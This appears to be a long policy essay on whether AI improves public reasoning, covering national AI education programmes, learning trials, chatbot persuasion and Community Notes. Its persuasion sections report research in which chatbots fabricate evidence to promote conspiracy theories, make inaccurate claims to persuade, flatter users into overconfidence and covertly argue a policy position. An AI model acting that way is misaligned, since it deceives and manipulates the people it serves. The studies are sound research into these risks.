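Malta's programme, AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for Everyone"), began in May 2026. Its three courses cover the basics of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning. Anyone who completes the courses and their assessments receives a certificate and a year of either ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, or Microsoft 365 Personal, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people began the programme and 15,839 finished it. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished, in a country of fewer than 600,000 people.

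These are high numbers for a voluntary course and suggest that a free subscription is a good incentive, but they are weak evidence of uplift. Finishing the course shows that someone learned a few things about AI, and the government has not reported how often people use their subscriptions or what for. Comparing people who finished with everyone else would not establish whether the programme helped, because those who finished had chosen to sign up. Malta also gives out standard commercial products, which are built to complete tasks quickly, whereas Estonia worked to make its app do the opposite.

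The public cannot see what Malta agreed to in return. In October 2026 the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to put the government's contract with OpenAI before parliament. According to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, Schembri refused on the grounds that it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information. He offered to let Carabott read it privately, on condition that its contents stayed confidential. His reply did not include the price or either side's obligations. An MP who accepted the offer could not tell voters about any problems with the deal. The programme is meant to make citizens better informed about AI, but they cannot judge one of their government's main decisions about it.

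Estonia has been more open than Malta about the risks of relying on a foreign company. AI Leap published the conclusions of a risk assessment it commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The 12 risks include a price rise that would strain the state budget and an app, controlled by an outside supplier, that conveys values that conflict with the Estonian state's. Building a replacement in Estonia is also risky, because it might be less capable and less secure.

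Other governments have tried versions of the same idea. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, but within months its parliament removed their status as official textbooks, so schools could choose not to use them. Malaysia launched a free online introduction to AI in January 2024, aiming to reach a million people.

### Practice with AI, exams without it

A trial in a Turkish high school shows how far students' performance with an AI tool can differ from their skill without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, worked with nearly a thousand mathematics students over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, then the students practised problems and took an exam without help. During practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave hints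 but not the answer, and a control group had only their books and notes.

PulseAugur's *AI tutors boost practice scores but harm unaided exam performance* reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users did 17% worse than the control group on the exam. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and did no harm on the exam, but it produced no better exam results than books and notes, so almost none of the practice gain lasted once the tool was gone. Teachers had also given the tutor, but not the ordinary chatbot, correct solutions and common mistakes, so some of its advantage may have come from being right more often, and not only from withholding answers.

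This is good evidence for Estonia's decision to replace the ordinary chatbot with one that asks questions, but weaker evidence that students will learn more with the replacement than without it. The closest test of that is OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT's "study mode", a similar step-by-step tutor, with more than 300 college students. The comparison group studied with web searches and videos, with AI summaries switched off. Students who were offered study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam, but on a neuroscience exam the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI counted everyone who was offered the tool, however little they used it. That is the right way to judge a national programme, because many people who are offered an app may not use it.

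Not all later studies have found harm, even from ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay on it, some with standard AI tools and some without. All of them then took tests unaided. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile, and they kept this advantage a week later. Their essays were about as good as those written without AI.

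The result may differ from the Turkish one because the students were doing different things. In mathematics practice, students learn mostly by working through the problems, so they miss most of the benefit when a chatbot does the working. Someone reading about a new topic needs clear explanations, which a chatbot can supply. A 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, two researchers with the AI company Anthropic, fits this account. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so the more able ones may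 have asked better questions.

In the largest of the 2026 trials, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, instructors in 55 science and mathematics classes built AI tools to suit their own courses, and researchers followed 7,200 students over full terms. The researchers measured learning only in classes that didn't allow AI in exams, so the improvement cannot come from students using AI during the test. The result supports Estonia's emphasis on training teachers first, but it doesn't show that the same app in every school would work as well.

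Most trials are far too short to detect dependence that builds up over years. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists many earlier trials. In one, 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. In another, 125 medical students in China had a week to revise orthopaedics.

Some studies cover longer periods, but they are not experiments. FutureEd describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) that compared mathematics results from before and after ChatGPT's release. On supervised exams, the share of word problems that students answered correctly fell to about 60%. The earlier share must have been roughly two-thirds, given the reported 25% drop in the odds. On unsupervised work, their answers to the same kind of problem improved. Their results on graphing problems, which were harder to hand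 over to a chatbot, did not decline. This counts against general explanations such as lost schooling during the pandemic. The researchers could not observe which students had used AI, but dependence on AI explains the pattern well.

The concentrated strategy also risks skill loss, because experts can come to depend on a tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, so other changes over the same months may have contributed to the drop.

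### Who gains most from equal access

Supporters of the broad strategy often expect AI to help weaker performers most. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained roughly twice that, while the most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The newer agents also seem to have learned something, because they kept part of their gain when the software temporarily failed.

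An experiment with small businesses in Kenya found the reverse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave a random selection of entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and tracked their revenue and profit. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well beforehand improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly became about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they picked and how they carried it out.

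The two results are compatible if the value of an AI tool depends on how much judgement its user has to supply. The support assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, and customers often have the same problems, so a novice could do well by copying its answers. Running a business is more open-ended. A chatbot may offer ten reasonable suggestions when only two suit a particular shop, and an owner who struggles to tell which two can end up worse off than with no advice.

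Voters who use a chatbot to think about a public decision are more like the Kenyan entrepreneurs. Suppose a chatbot lists five concerns about an AI company's safety tests. A reader who knows how such tests work will see which one is serious, while another may focus on the most alarming one. Equal access could then help the first reader reason better and lead the second to reason worse. A tool that gives narrower help, such as showing who paid for a test, would leave less to the user's judgement and might bring results closer to those in customer service. AI Leap faces a similar risk. If the students Luks worried about, who use AI superficially, gain nothing from the app or avoid it, the programme may widen the gap it was partly meant to close.

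### Which studies measured reasoning

Several of these studies measured the quality or amount of work that people produced with access to AI. These measures are useful to an employer, but they don't show whether the person understood the work.

| Study | What it measured | Was AI available at the time? | Reasoning or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics exams after practice | No | Reasoning, within one school subject |
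| Contractor and Reyes | Tests of facts and concepts, and essays | Not in the later tests | Knowledge and some reasoning |
| Shen and Tamkin | A quiz on a new software library | No | Knowledge and some reasoning |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Learning in science and mathematics classes | Not in exams | Knowledge and some reasoning |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Problems resolved per hour | Yes, except when the software failed | Output |
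| Otis and colleagues | Revenue and profit | Yes | Output, which depended on judgement |

The Kenyan trial may be the most relevant to the broad strategy, even though profit is a measure of output, because it tested whether AI advice helped people make better decisions in their own lives. None of the six studies tested whether people could assess a disputed public claim or find the flaw in an official's argument. The Estonian trial's tests of critical thinking would come closer to measuring those skills, if students take them unaided.

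In an experiment at Bocconi University in Italy, more than 1,000 students worked on a realistic assignment. According to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), access to ChatGPT made their work better and more coherent, while an exercise in causal reasoning broadened their thinking. The results suggest that a government wanting both benefits would have to pay for teaching as well as subscriptions. Estonia does so through its teachers, and Malta's three courses are a much smaller step in the same direction.

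Almost everyone now has a chatbot on their phone. For many tasks, how well people do without one matters little, just as few people now need to do long division by hand. Checking the chatbot itself is the exception. A citizen who asks it whether its maker's safety tests were sound needs some knowledge from another source to notice if the answer leaves something out.

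## Talking to AI about politics and false beliefs

Outside school, most people use AI as an ordinary chatbot, and some ask it about politics. Those who use it to look up facts seem to learn about as much as they would from a web search. A chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory can weaken even a strong belief in it. But chatbots can also talk people into false beliefs in much the same way, by quickly supplying many relevant facts or apparent facts.

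### Looking up political facts

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), its researchers Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 adults just after the UK general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had recently asked one about politics or current affairs, which amounts to about 13% of eligible voters. Most of those who had asked considered the answers accurate, though this doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

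The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

Both groups became better informed about the topics they researched. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by about 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by about 0.18, while the changes among search users were 0.08 and 0.10. The data cannot quite establish Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods worked equally well. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible, but the plausible values ran from 0.09 in favour of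 search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. Chatbot users finished sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* says that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is fair for people who look up facts on well-known issues. But the trial also gives little reason to expect that giving everyone a chatbot would help much, because nearly everyone already has a search engine. The participants were also paid to do research, and the chatbots they used (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral) are now old.

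Some other results are less reassuring. In the *Supplementary materials* to a study of chatbot-guided search, Jaidka and Furniturewala report that this kind of search delivers less relevant news and can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), an analysis of political conversations with chatbots, found that people's engagement and their confidence in dealing with politics mattered more for learning than the chatbot's explanations. If so, the people who most need to catch up may learn the least, as may also happen with Estonia's school app.

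People who bring political matters to an AI mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 89.5% of their requests are for help finding information, writing or processing documents. Someone might need to fill in a tax form or write to a council, for example. Better answers to such requests would be useful, but would do little to help a voter judge a disputed claim.

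### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Psychologists long doubted that facts could do much to change conspiracy believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the facts did not address each believer's own reasons. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut their reasons, and rated the statement again. A randomly chosen control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic instead.

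The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on the scale. The effect was still present two months later, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The number of participants in the main analysis fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the 20% reduction remained. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent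 experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The original team has also repeated the result with new participants. In the second of two experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In the control group, it fell by 1.4 points. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. Most of the others still believed it, but less firmly.

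The first experiment tested why the conversations work, by changing one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
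| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. This is good evidence that facts and arguments cause most of it, although the AI also told many more stories when it could not use them. The other features may still have smaller effects, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. For example, in three experiments, the conversations worked better on people who trusted AI, but still lowered belief by about 11 points among those with little trust in it.

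*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 participants, and Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the AI was persuasive whether people took it for a machine or a human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on breaking news, when a model has fewer established facts to use. The study took place in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

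The main obstacle to using this widely is that believers would have to start the conversation. The participants were paid, and someone who is sure that the moon landing was faked has little reason to ask a chatbot to argue otherwise. But one message may be enough. In *Just the Facts*, a single reply that addressed the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so a website or a relative could pass on such a reply.

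### The same method in reverse

Many of the same researchers then tested whether AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as it could rebut them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's standard version of the model, with safeguards, promoted the theories about as readily and as effectively.

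One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

Participants did not seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. When it promoted a theory rather than arguing against one, they rated its arguments as stronger, felt they had learned more, and considered it about equally unbiased. They also trusted AI more afterwards.

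The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. They also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments in favour had little effect on them. Corrections also brought belief below its starting level, but the researchers arranged those corrections, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out.

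Political persuasion works similarly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Offering plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the person's views and background, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

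The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They estimate that a model optimised in every way they tested would move people who initially disagreed by about 26 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information produced slightly more false claims and no more persuasion. More likely, a model that has to produce 20 or 25 supporting facts runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones. Listeners cannot easily tell them apart, because conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In that time people can judge whether a claim is specific and relevant to their own doubts, but they cannot check two dozen claims. A chatbot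 with good evidence can therefore correct a belief by the same means that another chatbot uses to create a false one.

AI can now persuade people better than very skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI may have an advantage partly because it can recall relevant evidence on hundreds of subjects within seconds, which no debater can do. *Just the Facts* suggests that people could be about as persuasive if they had comparable evidence to hand.

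Similar methods can influence voters' views of candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. They worked best on people who had opposed the AI's candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. In an experiment on a Massachusetts vote to legalise psychedelic drugs, where most people presumably had weaker opinions, the effects exceeded ten points.

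These are large effects for a single conversation. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point, although a change in a rating is not the same as a change in a vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they could not leave the conversation without dropping out of the study.

### Flattery and political slant

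A chatbot can also make someone's reasoning worse without trying to change their mind, by agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Steve Rathje and colleagues that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title builds up over time. This could make people less willing to discuss politics with anyone who disagrees.

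In a second trial by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, a version of GPT-4o that supported users' existing beliefs did no more harm to their factual knowledge than the ordinary version. The two findings can both be right, because the trial mainly measured belief in particular facts. Its measure of extremism counted only people who switched sides on an issue, so it would have missed someone who went from mild to strong support. A flattering chatbot may make a voter much more certain of what the facts imply without changing which facts they believe.

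An AI may help people more by disagreeing with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that took on a party identity. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, by disagreeing as a member of the person's own party or agreeing as a member of the other. Developers might still hesitate to build such a chatbot if their customers prefer agreement. Estonian students often complained that their school app asked too many questions, and a chatbot that questioned people's politics might be even less popular.

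Political slant can appear even when nobody intends it. Lin and colleagues instructed their models to stick to the facts, but across countries and models, they made substantially more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this may reflect imbalances in the models' knowledge. If so, telling a model to be truthful will not fully remove the slant, and equal access to a chatbot will not serve voters on each side equally well.

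The effect of learning is also easy to mistake for slant. In the first trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who researched a topic with a chatbot became more favourable to progressive views, but so did people who used a search engine. Without the search group, this would have looked like political bias in the chatbots.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Nearly all of these experiments put people in a conversation about a political subject that the researchers had chosen. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot that people could use for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal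 basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had almost no effect, moving opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If people had been voting on the policy, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. The main reason is that the subject rarely came up. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of those with the secretly persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic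 income. Hidden arguments about abortion, immigration or the war in Iran would probably have had even fewer openings, because users were less likely to mention those subjects than jobs and the economy.

This makes it less likely that a company could quietly change a country's politics by adding political arguments to conversations about holidays and recipes. It is also a reason to expect less from the broad strategy, since a chatbot has few chances to inform people about politics if they seldom mention it.

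Hidden slant is more of a concern when users raise a subject themselves. In a smaller test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, and the test resembles a voter asking a slanted chatbot a direct question.

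In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, and many more were likely to see AI summaries in their search results (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). States United's *AI and Elections* collected about 900 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI to voters' questions in several states, and found that the answers did not consistently direct people to authoritative sources. Far fewer than 15% of voters can decide a close election, and voters who consult the same model may all pick up the same error.

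### What developers can change

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to rebut them hardly changed. The share of plainly false claims it made in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%. The later model GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

Accuracy is not a complete safeguard. Even with the instruction, the AI raised belief in the theories by an average of 4.6 points, and the researchers' fact-checking rated 91% of those theories false. A model can make a weak case look stronger by choosing true facts that support it and leaving out the rest. A useful test of a political chatbot would therefore check what its answers omit as well as whether each sentence is true.

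Developers also shape persuasiveness through training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions. That is more than the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. The more persuasive version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate. Its users had no obvious way to know that its persuasiveness or accuracy had changed.

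People can build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would not stop a campaign or a foreign government from doing the same, though they would still have to get people to talk to their chatbot.

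A company whose chatbot people already use every day does not have that problem, so its choices matter more. Vargiu and Nai want developers to disclose what they train their models to do, and regulators to limit the use of AI in political campaigns. In the example of the AI project that needs a permit, a voter who asks whether the safety tests were sound may well be asking the applicant's own chatbot. Outsiders could ask several companies' chatbots the same question and compare what each leaves out, but they would have to keep repeating the comparison because a company can change its chatbot's instructions at any time.

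## Community Notes and AI-written corrections

A chatbot can correct a false belief only if someone talks to it about that belief. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also reaches people who never asked for a correction. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. If enough raters find a note helpful, X shows it under the post to everyone. This is a clear example of the broad strategy because readers don't have to learn a skill or open a tool. Forethought has proposed extending such notes to everything people read online.

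X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021. Its engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted the idea. AI has written some of X's notes since September 2025.

### How X decides which notes to show

A simple vote would let the larger political camp choose the notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites evidence that contributors tend to write critical notes on their opponents' posts and to rate their opponents' notes as unhelpful. X therefore looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method, which begins by predicting how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 0 means unhelpful and 1 means helpful:

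$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i<sub>u</sub>* is higher for generous raters, and *i<sub>n</sub>* is the note's own term, which is higher for notes that people like regardless of their own viewpoint. The last two numbers are viewpoint scores for the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The system estimates these scores from patterns in past ratings, without being given raters' politics, and the scores closely follow the left–right divide.

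A computer picks all these numbers at once, to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the real ratings. The rest penalises large numbers, and the penalty on the note's own term is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. The calculation therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if the note's own term still reached 0.40.

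Suppose two notes correct the same politician. The first calls the politician a liar, and the second links to the official figures. Each gets 20 ratings, 18 of them "helpful". To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and the viewpoint score is +1 for camp A and −1 for camp B.

| | "Helpful" ratings from camp A | "Helpful" ratings from camp B | Note's viewpoint score | Note's own term | Does X show it? |
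|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Second note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the first note, the prediction should be 1 for camp A and 0 for camp B, which requires 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 for camp A and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 for camp B. For the second note, the prediction should be 0.9 for both camps, so the viewpoint term is 0 and the note's own term is 0.5. The penalties change these results by less than 0.01. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have shown both notes.

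The penalties matter more if only camp A has rated the first note. Those ratings could mean that the note is excellent or that it is partisan. Because the penalty on the note's own term is heavier, the calculation assigns five-sixths of the enthusiasm to viewpoint, and the note's own term is again about 0.1. A note therefore cannot qualify until people from the other camp have rated it.

This makes it hard for an organised group to get a note shown, but not to get one hidden. Ten more supporters from camp A would leave the first note at 0.1, but ten more people from camp B rating the second note unhelpful would pull it below 0.3, and X would take it down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a possible case. A Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, and the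 note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. The campaign may not have caused this, because ordinary ratings can also change a note's status, but the magazine found at least 20 other such requests from this channel or another.

As a partial defence, the 2022 system ignored raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than two-thirds of the time. This would exclude people who vote against everything from the other side, but it could miss raters with a good record who join a single campaign.

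Opposing camps can agree on something false, but Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Notes also seem to change beliefs. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

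### How much notes reduce sharing

In a test, Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and not to others. Those who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post. This is strong evidence of how notes affect individual decisions, but it does not show how they affect a post's overall spread, because a person who decides not to share a post also keeps it from their followers.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much a visible note reduces the spread of a post. The study followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which volunteers had proposed notes. X showed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that never got a visible note but had been spreading in the same way until the note appeared. Posts with a visible note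 got 46.1% fewer reposts after it appeared, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole life, because about three-quarters of the reposts had come before the note.

| Time between post and note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a quick note may also differ from the others in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with most sharing happening on the first day. A larger study by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, supports the main result with a different method. It compared changes in reposting before and after notes appeared, across 237,180 posts, and estimated that later spread fell by 61.2%. The University of Giessen's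 *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* adds that users were 94.3% more likely to delete a post once it had a note.

Nobody knows what share of all misleading posts get a note, because there is no reliable way to find every misleading post. Slaughter and colleagues followed posts that had at least one proposed note, and only 16.9% of them got a visible one. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The first note typically took 10.4 hours to appear and a verdict took another 7.2 hours, but 87.9% of notes never got enough votes for a verdict. A note that took 18 hours would fall in the second row of the table and prevent roughly one repost in eight.

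In July 2026 Elon Musk, the owner of X, said that X would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). If the messages go to people who saw a post before its note appeared, they could make up for some of the delay.

Notes do not seem to make the people they correct more careful, so volunteers have to keep correcting the same people. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction and found no overall change in how much they posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted about 10% more afterwards.

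### AI note writers

X announced in July 2025 that anyone could build an AI note writer, and it admitted the first that September. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, such as whether the links work and whether the notes address the post's claim without adding opinions. It can then submit a limited number of notes a day, rising to 500 if raters like them. Both people and AI write notes, but only people rate them and decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement.

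AI's share of the notes shown to the public has grown quickly. In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes shown each day, by Columbia Journalism Review's count. In June 2026, one AI system, X's own Community Writer, wrote 52%. X now shows 86% more notes a day than before AI writers joined, so AI has not simply replaced human work. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a visible note had no proposed human note, and another 30% had no AI note.

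The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that in the first seven months, 18.0% of AI notes became visible, compared with 8.9% of human ones. This gap can overstate the quality of AI notes because AI writers could work only on posts that users had already flagged, while people can write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees, where a note has little chance of getting enough ratings.

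Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI writer that produced 1,614 notes over three months, and compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher, but the advantage shrank among people with stronger views, particularly on the right. Yet only 13% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI had to wait for users to flag a post. Its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

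X's AI note writer has since become much faster. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time. But every note still needs about ten ratings, and AI doesn't shorten the wait for them much. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes.

Raters' time is therefore the main constraint, and too many AI notes could exhaust the volunteers. The early figures are encouraging. The R Street Institute calculates that AI writers used 304 ratings for each note that became visible, while human writers used 908. X's writer saves ratings partly by withdrawing notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. However, DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes are still waiting for more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three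 years.

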